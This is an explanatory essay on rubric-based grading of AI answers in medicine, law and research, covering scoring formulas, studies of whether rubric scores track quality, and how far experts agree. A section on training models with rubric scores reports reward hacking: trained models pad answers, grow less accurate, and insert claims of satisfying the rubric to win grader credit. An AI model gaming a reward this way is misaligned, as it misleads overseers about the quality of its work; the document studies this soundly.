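score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

Evaluators then limit the result to between 0 and 1. Only the lower limit has any effect, because a perfect reply earns all the positive points, for a result of 1, and negative criteria only subtract.

Suppose a doctor writes five criteria for the student's message from the first section, "My head really hurts, what should I do?" A short reply says only that he should go to an emergency department if the pain came on suddenly. A long reply asks good questions, explains the possible causes and recommends a painkiller, but also tells him to wait until morning before seeing anyone.

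| Criterion | Doctor's points | Equal points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care if the pain was sudden | +10 | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Asks whether the pain came on suddenly | +5 | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions bleeding around the brain as a possibility | +3 | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to treat an ordinary headache | +2 | +5 | Not met | Met |
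| Tells him to wait until morning | −8 | −5 | Not met | Met |

The positive points add up to 20 in both columns. With the doctor's points, the short reply scores 10/20 = 0.50 and the long one scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 8)/20 = 0.10. With equal points, the short reply scores 5/20 = 0.25 and the long one scores (15 − 5)/20 = 0.50. The ranking reverses although every mark stays the same. The short reply scores higher when the points for emergency care plus the size of the penalty exceed the points for the other three criteria combined. These totals are 18 and 10 with the doctor's points, and 10 and 15 with equal points.

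A third reply that only told the student to wait until morning would score −8/20 = −0.40 with the doctor's points. If the evaluator raises each negative score to zero, this dangerous reply scores the same as a blank page. The evaluator can instead average the scores first and raise only a negative average to zero. If a model scores 0.50 on one prompt and −0.40 on another, adjusting each score gives an average of 0.25, while averaging first gives 0.05. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HealthBench scoring with the adjustment on every reply. Inspect Evals and Akyürek and colleagues, who also follow HealthBench's method, adjust only the final average. Averaging first seems better, because harmful replies then lower a model's average more than blank ones do. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

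Overlapping criteria can give one issue more weight than the writer intended. Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench case in which a haemophilia patient keeps bleeding and is losing blood pressure. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two and deducts 10 for not directing them to emergency help. Mentioning fluids earns 7 points, and giving specific dosing of clotting factor earns 8. The reply they graded covered only the fluids, so it scored (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12. An opening sentence telling the user to call for help would have raised the score to (10 + 7)/25 = 0.68. Emergency help may deserve that much weight, but the two criteria together make it worth 20 points, although each shows only 10.

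The score also depends on whether the writer penalizes dangerous advice or rewards its absence. Suppose the doctor replaces the last criterion in the headache rubric with "does not tell him to wait until morning", worth +8. The short reply now scores 18/28 = 0.64 instead of 0.50, and a blank page scores 8/28 = 0.29 instead of 0. Akyürek and colleagues offer an alternative formula that removes this effect by adding the total possible penalty to both the numerator and the denominator. For the original rubric, it gives the short reply (10 + 8)/(20 + 8) = 0.64 and the blank page 0.29, so the scores look more generous. They use this formula to compare categories of criteria, some of which contain only negative criteria, and keep the usual one for overall scores.

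Harvey's score uses the same fraction, and Harvey interprets it as the percentage of a lawyer-quality piece of work that the model completes. This interpretation holds only if the points are proportional to the work, which the formula can't guarantee.

### How the main rubrics differ

| Benchmark | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | Who wrote the criteria | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 research requests | 20 to 43 | People with science or engineering backgrounds | Model graders, checked against nine people |
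| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | Median of 11 | 262 physicians | GPT-4.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 clinician conversations | Varies by case | Physicians | GPT-5.4 |
| PRBench | 1,100 law and finance questions | 10 to 30 | Lawyers and finance professionals | o4-mini |
| BigLaw Bench | Legal tasks, mostly private | Varies by task | Harvey's legal researchers | A model grader |

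All five use criteria written for the individual prompt, which can specify the exact fact or warning that a good answer needs. HealthBench also has 34 criteria that its physicians agreed on and reused across many conversations, such as whether a reply refers an emergency early and clearly. Evaluators can use these shared criteria to measure one behaviour over thousands of replies, and Borgohain and Mariathas had 60,896 physician marks on them to analyse. The shared criteria are more general, so evaluators can't use them to check whether a reply gives the right dose for a particular patient. Using both kinds, as HealthBench does, seems sensible.

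Harvey's BigLaw Bench has a separate source score, which measures whether the model supports the required points with references to the right document. If a rubric requires the reply to state that a termination fee is $10 million, the source score depends on whether the reply also shows where that figure comes from. A combined score could hide the fact that a model is usually right but leaves a lawyer to check everything.

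The number of criteria affects how closely a score reflects an answer's details. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* uses only three to six per question, so one wrong mark can change a score a lot. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses exactly 30 per case and gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than a threshold number, which physicians helped to set. With a long list, each mark matters less, but a model can gain points by mentioning everything it can think of. Sharma and colleagues found a modest tendency for longer reports to score higher for two of their three agents, though they think this partly reflects useful content.

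HealthBench Professional penalizes long replies. It subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reran the test on 22 models, applied this penalty to each reply's score before averaging.

Instead of adding up points, a grader can require an answer to meet every criterion. In PhysicianBench, also part of InclusionMed, an AI agent works with simulated patient records and passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 9% of the 670 checkpoints but 38% of the 100 cases. All-or-nothing grading suits work in which one missed step can harm a patient, as long as every checkpoint is essential. It would be a poor fit for ResearchRubrics, because many of its criteria are optional.

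Nearly all of these benchmarks routinely use model graders, since HealthBench alone has 48,562 criteria to mark for each model tested. The choice of grader may affect the result. In the original HealthBench results, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60. It scored about 0.51 when the Inspect Evals team ran it on 250 of the conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The smaller sample may explain part of the gap, but anyone comparing two rubric scores should check that the same grader produced both.

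## Do rubric scores track the quality of an answer?

Evaluators usually take a higher rubric score to mean a better answer. This is hard to check because it requires a second measure of quality, and outside evidence is often misleading. Whether a legal brief wins, for example, can depend on the facts and the law rather than on how good the brief is. Two research teams avoided this problem in 2026 by creating differences in quality themselves and testing whether the scores reflected them.

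### Lawyers grading with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI, compares rubric scoring with comparative judgement on 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench. The tasks include drafting counterarguments to a brief and preparing a checklist for closing a deal. The researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same one.

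The graders were 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received three answers, one from each level. On some tasks they scored all three with Harvey's rubric, and on others they chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

The researchers then ranked the three levels on each task by each method. They used average scores for rubrics and a Bradley-Terry model for comparisons, which estimates the strengths that best explain how often each level beat the others. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well each ranking matches the intended order. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for a random order. With three levels, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5.

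The mean correlation was 0.908 for comparative judgement and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, compared with 4.74 minutes for a rubric score. The table shows how often each method put the higher level ahead, which guessing would do on half of the tasks.

| Levels | Rubric scores | Comparative judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 60% of tasks | 93% of tasks |
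| Excellent above good | 53% | 83% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 57% | 97% |

These results describe groups of lawyers, since each task had about 17 judgements per level or pair. Splitting the lawyers by experience left fewer judgements per task, and the correlations for comparative judgement fell to between 0.22 and 0.74. They were still higher than the rubric correlations in every group.

The study's weak point is its assumption that the "excellent" answers were better. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought the differences were realistic, but they were not large. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real draft may be thorough but unclear. The prompts may also have left traces of style that a lawyer can recognise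 without reading closely. These would have little effect on rubric scores, so the study may exaggerate the advantage of comparisons.

The prompts may also have changed little of what the rubrics check. The same model wrote the answers at all three levels, using the same excerpts of the same documents. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the correlation with the intended order was −0.250, and excellent answers outscored good ones on only seven of the 30 tasks, whereas random grading errors would give about 15. The excellent answers may therefore have met slightly fewer criteria or earned more penalties. If so, the rubrics measured a real difference between the answers, but not the one the prompts were meant to create. The lawyers' scores covered the whole range, so the researchers ruled out the simpler explanation that nearly every answer scored close to full marks.

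So the figure of 0.150 shows that rubric scores can differ sharply from experienced lawyers' overall judgement, even when the rubrics come from experts, but not that the scores are almost random. The result is more believable because Harvey had little to gain from finding this about its own rubrics.

### What a comparison can't show

*JudgmentBench* offers two explanations for why the lawyers did better with comparisons, though its experiment can't separate them. People may find it easier to tell two things apart than to put a value on one, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927. Or legal work may have qualities, such as persuasiveness, that experienced lawyers recognise but can't list in advance.

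Rubrics show why an answer got its score. If a lawyer prefers draft B, the developer doesn't learn whether draft A missed a clause or invented a court case. With a rubric, a second lawyer can check each mark, and someone with different priorities can change the points and recalculate the score.

Comparing pairs saves less time as the number of answers grows. At the median times above, comparing every pair is faster than scoring each answer when there are up to five answers, but slightly slower when there are six. Evaluators can skip some pairs, but this makes the ranking less certain.

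The researchers recommend comparative judgement as the default for legal evaluations, with rubrics for when someone needs diagnostic detail. That is sensible advice for choosing between a few models, but a hospital can't use a ranking to find out whether a chatbot makes dangerous mistakes. A rubric might work, but only if the score falls when an answer contains one.

### Adding one error to an answer

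Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Rubrics Fail*. They collected answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a test built from online clinical cases. A second model then added one error to each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications (reasons a patient shouldn't have a treatment) and invented studies. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, the second model changed the suggested painkiller from paracetamol or ibuprofen to aspirin, which can give children a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome.

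Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Farrow and colleagues graded both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric and usual model grader. They summarised the results with the paired AUROC, a version of a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups:

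paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

It is 1 if the original always scores higher than the version with the error, and 0.5 if the scores don't separate them at all.

| Benchmark | Original scores higher | Tie | Version with the error scores higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
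| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because its rubrics averaged only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. The 11.2% of HealthBench pairs in which the error seemed to help probably reflect inconsistent grading, since 13% of the pairs changed category when Farrow and colleagues reran the same grader on the same answers.

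The rubrics caught some types of error much more often than others. The table gives HealthBench results for six of the 13 types. The second column is only a rough guide because it comes from nine pairs per type. The last column shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the content that the error changed.

| Error | Reviews saying it could change care | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
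|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 0.516 | 95% |

The last column explains most of the pattern. A doctor writing a rubric for the student with the sudden headache can foresee that a bad reply might tell him to wait until morning, but is unlikely to foresee one that sends him to hospital and also recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. No criterion in the headache rubric from the previous section mentions a dose, so this reply would score as well as one with the right dose. To catch every wrong number, the doctor would have to list every number a reply might contain.

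A relevant criterion often isn't enough either. The criteria that concerned the altered content, taken alone, had a paired AUROC of only 0.609, and 0.616 for doses. One likely reason is that a criterion can name a drug without stating the right dose.

Each of these artificial errors changed only a small part of a fairly long answer, so it would be unreasonable to expect each one to lower the score by much. But a score that usually doesn't change at all can't be evidence that an answer is free of such errors.

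### Specific or general criteria

A general criterion such as "the response must be medically accurate" covers errors that nobody foresaw, but the grader has to find those errors unaided, as when grading without a reference answer.

Farrow and colleagues measured this trade-off on 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical research questions. With 12 general criteria, results depended heavily on the grader. On the hardest pairs, the small model Qwen3-14B had a paired AUROC of 0.397, so it scored the false answer higher more often than the correct one. With an average of 29 specific criteria per question, weak and strong graders performed more alike. Most of the benefit came from criteria that named a medical fact. When the researchers removed these, the paired AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, the test favoured the specific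 criteria because the model that wrote them had seen the research behind the correct answers.

Specific criteria also produce more consistent marks. When three leading models graded the same HealthBench answers, any two agreed on 88% to 91% of marks for question-specific criteria, but only 71% to 82% for the general criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations.

On HealthBench, general criteria separated original answers from those with a wrong treatment or needless urgency about as well as relevant specific criteria did, but they were close to useless for detecting wrong doses and thresholds. A sensible rubric would therefore use general criteria for broad matters such as urgency, and include the exact figure wherever a wrong number could cause harm.

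HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but their paired AUROC was not reliably higher. Among pairs that weren't tied, the original answer scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% of the time with the longest. Each irrelevant criterion gives the grader another chance to break a tie by mistake.

### Looking for errors directly

Farrow and colleagues also told the grader, GPT-4.1, which errors to look for by turning their 13 definitions into penalty criteria, which they applied to the HealthBench answers. The grader detected 91% of the invented evidence, 86% of the needless urgency and 62% of the wrong treatments. It found only 31% of the wrong doses and 17% of the wrong thresholds, although the criteria described both kinds of error.

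Even the 91% is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4.1 also flagged real studies as fabricated. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, it still flagged 29 of them. In one case, its explanation was that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also flagged eight of ten real studies from before 2024. Its verdicts seem to have depended more on the presence of a specific citation than on whether the study existed. Another criterion, for failing to ask the patient for information, didn't help find the added errors because GPT-4.1 judged that it applied to about 45% of the original answers.

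Searching the web worked better for checking doses. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched for evidence on each and judged whether the results supported it. The test used 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. GPT-4.1 picked out the added error as a claim in 89% of cases and flagged 88% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors.

It also flagged the corresponding content in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of the flagged content may have been real mistakes by o3. Until someone knows how many, the method is more useful for giving a doctor a list of claims to check than for producing a score.

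### Rubrics that models write

Many developers have a model write the rubrics, because experts can't write enough of them. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of replies for *RubricBench*, all of which people had already judged for the better reply. They selected difficult cases, including many where the worse reply was longer, neater or more confident. Human annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the replies. Language models then tried to pick the better reply with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written one. The table shows how often four of the seven models were right.

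| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics or revising them several times barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash was right 58% of the time with its own full rubric and 75% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human one.

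Zhang and colleagues tested five methods for generating rubrics, which recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Of the criteria the methods produced, 54% to 76% matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of these may be reasonable, since a different person might have included them, but others reversed the verdict. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to ask for the rate. The model's rubric required a correct calculation, so it favoured a reply that assumed 3% over one that asked.

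The gap may be smaller on ordinary queries, because the selection favoured pairs that mislead a careless judge. The models are also at least several months old, and newer ones may write better rubrics.

Human rubrics did much better in RubricBench than in *JudgmentBench*, most likely because many of the worse replies in RubricBench broke a requirement that someone could infer from the instruction, such as the need to ask for a missing number. The legal answers in *JudgmentBench* differed in depth and nuance, which are hard to turn into yes-or-no items. The models in RubricBench also had to choose between two replies, so the results fit a suggestion in *JudgmentBench* that graders could use a rubric as a guide while comparing answers instead of adding up its points.

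### Training a model to raise its score

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. The model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Flaws in a rubric matter much more here than in an ordinary test, because training reinforces any way of earning points without improving the answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions and checked the results with three leading models from different companies. One problem was a weak grader. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, all three checking models rejected 39% of newly earned criteria early in training and 65% later on. Typically, the grader had given credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or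 implied a point without stating it. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

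Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the criteria is a plausible cause. In the rubrics they analysed, 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 23%. A model can therefore gain points by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and the judges were all language models. But model judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the original model's shorter ones is hard to explain as bias.

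The effect of rubric training varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on rubrics for clinical consultations wrote four times as much as before. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained model. Rubric training can therefore improve answers, but a rising score alone doesn't show that it has.

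Trained models also learn to appeal to the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned high marks partly because they contained statements that they were correct or satisfied the rubric. At one stage of training, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of cases, and in those cases the scores could not be used to identify the best answer.

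## How far do experts agree with one another?

Training a model on rubric scores passes on the judgement of whoever wrote and applied the rubric, and someone else with the same qualifications might have judged differently. HealthBench lets us measure on a large scale how often that happens in medicine, because it includes many replies that at least two doctors independently marked against the same criteria.

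### Doctors marking the same reply

In February 2026 Borgohain and Mariathas published an analysis of 60,896 of these marks, which 186 doctors gave on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. The doctors disagreed on the mark in 22.5% of cases.

The doctors agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two doctors marking at random in that proportion would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646 of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. This is approximate because about 6% of cases had more than two graders, and a single dissenter among five counts as disagreement. When each pair of doctors is counted separately, they disagreed 22.0% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.38.

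Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at why some marks were "met" and others "not met". Differences between doctors account for 2.4% of the variation, so few doctors were consistently harsh or lenient. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%.

That 81.8% overstates how much the doctors disagree, although Borgohain and Mariathas come close to treating it as the amount of disagreement. Their model has no separate term for the reply, so the remainder also includes differences in quality between replies that both doctors noticed. The disagreement can be roughly estimated from the kappa of 0.36 to 0.38, which means that a bit over a third of the variation is common to two doctors marking the same case. The criterion accounts for 16 points of that, so about 21 points must come from the differences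 in quality that both doctors noticed. That still leaves roughly 60% of the variation as disagreement or inconsistency, which is a lot.

Most of the obvious explanations account for little of the disagreement. The criterion explains 4% to 7% of it. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

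Missing information did affect how far the experts agreed. In a separate exercise, doctors had tagged some of the users' messages according to whether they lacked important context or raised a question that medicine has not settled.

| Type of message | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

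Doctors can disagree about a reply when the question leaves out details. If a student writes only "My head really hurts, what should I do?", a doctor who imagines a sudden, violent pain will want the reply to send the student to hospital, while one who imagines a hangover will not. Unsettled medical evidence may cause less disagreement, because doctors can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, the one about expressing uncertainty had the least disagreement, at 19.2%, and the one about asking for more context had the most, at 30.0%.

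But these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting every vague message would leave most of it. Some of the rest may arise because the same doctor would judge the same case differently a second time. No doctor in HealthBench marked a case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

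### Other fields and other questions

HealthBench is fairly typical. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better of two research reports in each of 5,651 pairs. Physicians marked written answers as correct or incorrect for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), and maternal health experts rated an assistant's advice for *MATRI* (2026).

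Clinicians have also built a general-purpose grading tool called OMNI. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) tested it on 250 outputs with 15 graders. The tool covers ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy. Graders mark each one "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree", "strongly agree" or not applicable.

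| What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: is the criterion met? | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
| German clinical questions: is the answer correct? | 80% to 89% | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Research reports: which is better? | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| GDPval: which piece of work is better? | 70.8% | not reported |
| *MATRI*: is the advice correct? | not reported | 0.45 |
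| *MATRI*: is it well communicated? | not reported | 0.14 |
| OMNI: exact rating | 31% to 53% | 0.49 to 0.80 |
| OMNI: broadly agree or disagree | 59% to 80% | not reported |

The corrected figures use different coefficients, so small differences between rows mean little. OMNI's coefficient, for example, gives partial credit for near misses, so it can be high even when exact agreement is low.

Experts tend to agree more on whether an answer is correct than on more subjective judgements. The physicians who marked the German answers had an average alpha of about 0.60 on correctness but only 0.21 on how difficult the questions were. Among the research reports, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. But experts can disagree on factual questions too. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts who checked whether answers stated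 particular claims had an alpha of only 0.53. Across the whole labelling task, alpha ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure is based on just 16 claims.

Cornelisse and colleagues point out that OMNI's graders agreed much more often when "agree" and "strongly agree" were counted as the same answer. They infer that much of the variation was in the strength of ratings, not their direction. That is probably true, but merging ratings also makes chance agreement more likely when most ratings are favourable. For example, when clinicians graded Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies to questions from Reddit, over 90% of ratings were favourable on nine of the ten qualities.

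### What a panel of three buys

The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask several experts and take a majority vote. How much this helps is easy to work out in an idealised case. Suppose every question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and each grader picks the right one with probability p, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

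If agreement is 71%, p is about 0.82. (The equation also has the solution 0.18, because graders who are usually wrong agree just as often. Only outside knowledge rules that out.) A majority of three is right when all three graders are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

So two extra graders cut the share of wrong labels from 18% to 8%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

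| Agreement between two graders | One grader is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 71% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

GDPval's 71% doesn't fit this model exactly, because Patwardhan and colleagues allow ties and give half credit when only one grader calls a tie. The 71.4% for research reports gives almost the same answer.

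### The ceiling on measured agreement

Disagreement between experts limits how well any other grader can score against their labels, just as errors in an answer key limit a model's score. In the idealised case, a grader who was always right would match a single expert's labels only 82% of the time and the majority label of three experts 92%.

Comparing a model with a panel can also make the model look better than it is. A model as good as one expert would match another expert 71% of the time but a majority of three other experts 77% of the time, because the majority is wrong less often. The model would then seem to agree with the experts better than they agree with one another. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, warns against reading its own results this way. On one quality, two experts had a kappa of 0.40 with each other, while two model graders had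 kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average.

An extreme example comes from *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), in which 80 trained raters scored people speaking a second language. On average, two raters' scores correlated at only 0.39, and one rater's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the mean of all 80. But that mean had almost no random error, so another 80 raters from the same pool would have produced nearly the same one. An automated scorer can therefore predict the group's view better than a typical member does, though this doesn't show that the group is right.

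*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their choices. That bound is too low in the idealised case, where a perfect grader matches an expert 82% of the time. It is about right if experts disagree because neither report in a pair is better. Suppose all experts agree on 42% of pairs and choose at random on the other 58%. Two experts still agree 71% of the time, but no model can be expected to match an expert more often than that. A panel of three doesn't raise the limit, because its vote on those 58% of pairs is also random.

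Under either explanation, all three graders would agree on 56.5% of pairs, close to the 57.8% that *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* reports, so three graders per item aren't enough to show which explanation is right. With five graders, a three-to-two split would occur on about 21% of pairs if errors were independent and about 36% if the disagreements came from coin tosses. A small study with five experts per item could therefore reveal more about the ceiling than a large one with two or three.

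### When graders aren't independent

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the graders share. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes such a mistake by medical experts, who were asked what relation a sentence expressed between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a form of joint damage. The sentence was about a physician who first identified the relationship between the two. The experts answered that one causes the other, which is true but not stated in the sentence, so a panel of three experts would have confirmed the wrong label. Ordinary crowdworkers did not make the mistake because they read more literally.

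Even a modest amount of shared error greatly lowers the accuracy implied by a given agreement rate. Suppose all experts give the same wrong answer on 10% of items and make independent errors on the rest, with overall agreement still at 71%. Each expert is then right only 72% of the time, and a majority of three is right 80% of the time. No panel, however large, can exceed 90%. The agreement rate alone doesn't reveal whether experts share errors.

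A majority answer can exist even when experts agree little, and three graders always produce one on a yes-or-no question. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers. At least two gave the same answer on 92% of questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.34.

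The arithmetic is also valid only if there is a right answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, they each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

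Agreement was lowest on how clearly a reply explained the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said they gave high marks only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 from one and a 4 from the other gives a 3, a score neither would defend. Adding more psychiatrists would mostly show how many hold each view.

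Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or adjudication would help, because one side would have to abandon its clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic here. Both psychiatrists could presumably agree on whether a reply contains the reminder, but they disagree about how much it should count. If a rubric made the reminder a separate yes-or-no criterion, their marks might match. The dispute would then be about how many points the criterion is worth, which an evaluator could see and decide. The small effect of individual doctors in HealthBench, which uses yes-or-no criteria, fits this idea, although its subject matter is different.

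The low correlations may also exaggerate the disagreement. If most replies are of similar quality, experts have little real difference to detect, and most of the variation in scores comes from small differences in taste. Scores for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from the panel's average by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit disorder. Experts differ most where mistakes are most dangerous, which is worrying, but the gap is only 0.14 points.

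### Noise or information?

Researchers differ on how to treat disagreement among experts. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat it as a defect wherever judgements ought to be the same. For example, the student with the headache shouldn't get different advice depending on which doctor is on duty. They distinguish level noise (some people are harsher than others), pattern noise (people react differently to particular cases) and occasion noise (the same person judges differently on another day). Borgohain and Mariathas classify the 2.4% in HealthBench as level noise and the large remainder as pattern and occasion noise.

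On this view a gold label is an estimate of the right answer, and averaging more independent judgements improves the estimate. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls the classic example, a livestock competition in which the average guess of an ox's weight was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Those guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but if one person thinks a remark expresses gratitude and two others think it expresses approval, there is no comparable way to check who is right.

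Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement is information. In their project, one sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone who read it marked it as saying that antibiotics treat typhus. Another said that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Readers disagreed about whether that sentence also said antibiotics treat typhus, and their disagreement was a correct sign that it was vague. Aroyo and Welty add that stricter guidelines can remove such disagreement without improving the labels, because they force people to make choices they don't believe in.

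*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided people. This suggests that the disagreement often comes from the text or the instructions, though hard texts may also lead both people and models to make more mistakes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for keeping the variation while accepting that some of it is plain error. That is more convincing than Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", because ten times the safe dose of a painkiller is dangerous even if three doctors overlook it.

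The form that raters fill in can also create disagreement. If two raters with identical views both think "yes" and "no" are reasonable but have to choose one, they may give opposite answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. When they compared five models as graders of toxic online comments, the model that looked best against ordinary gold labels performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for this effect.

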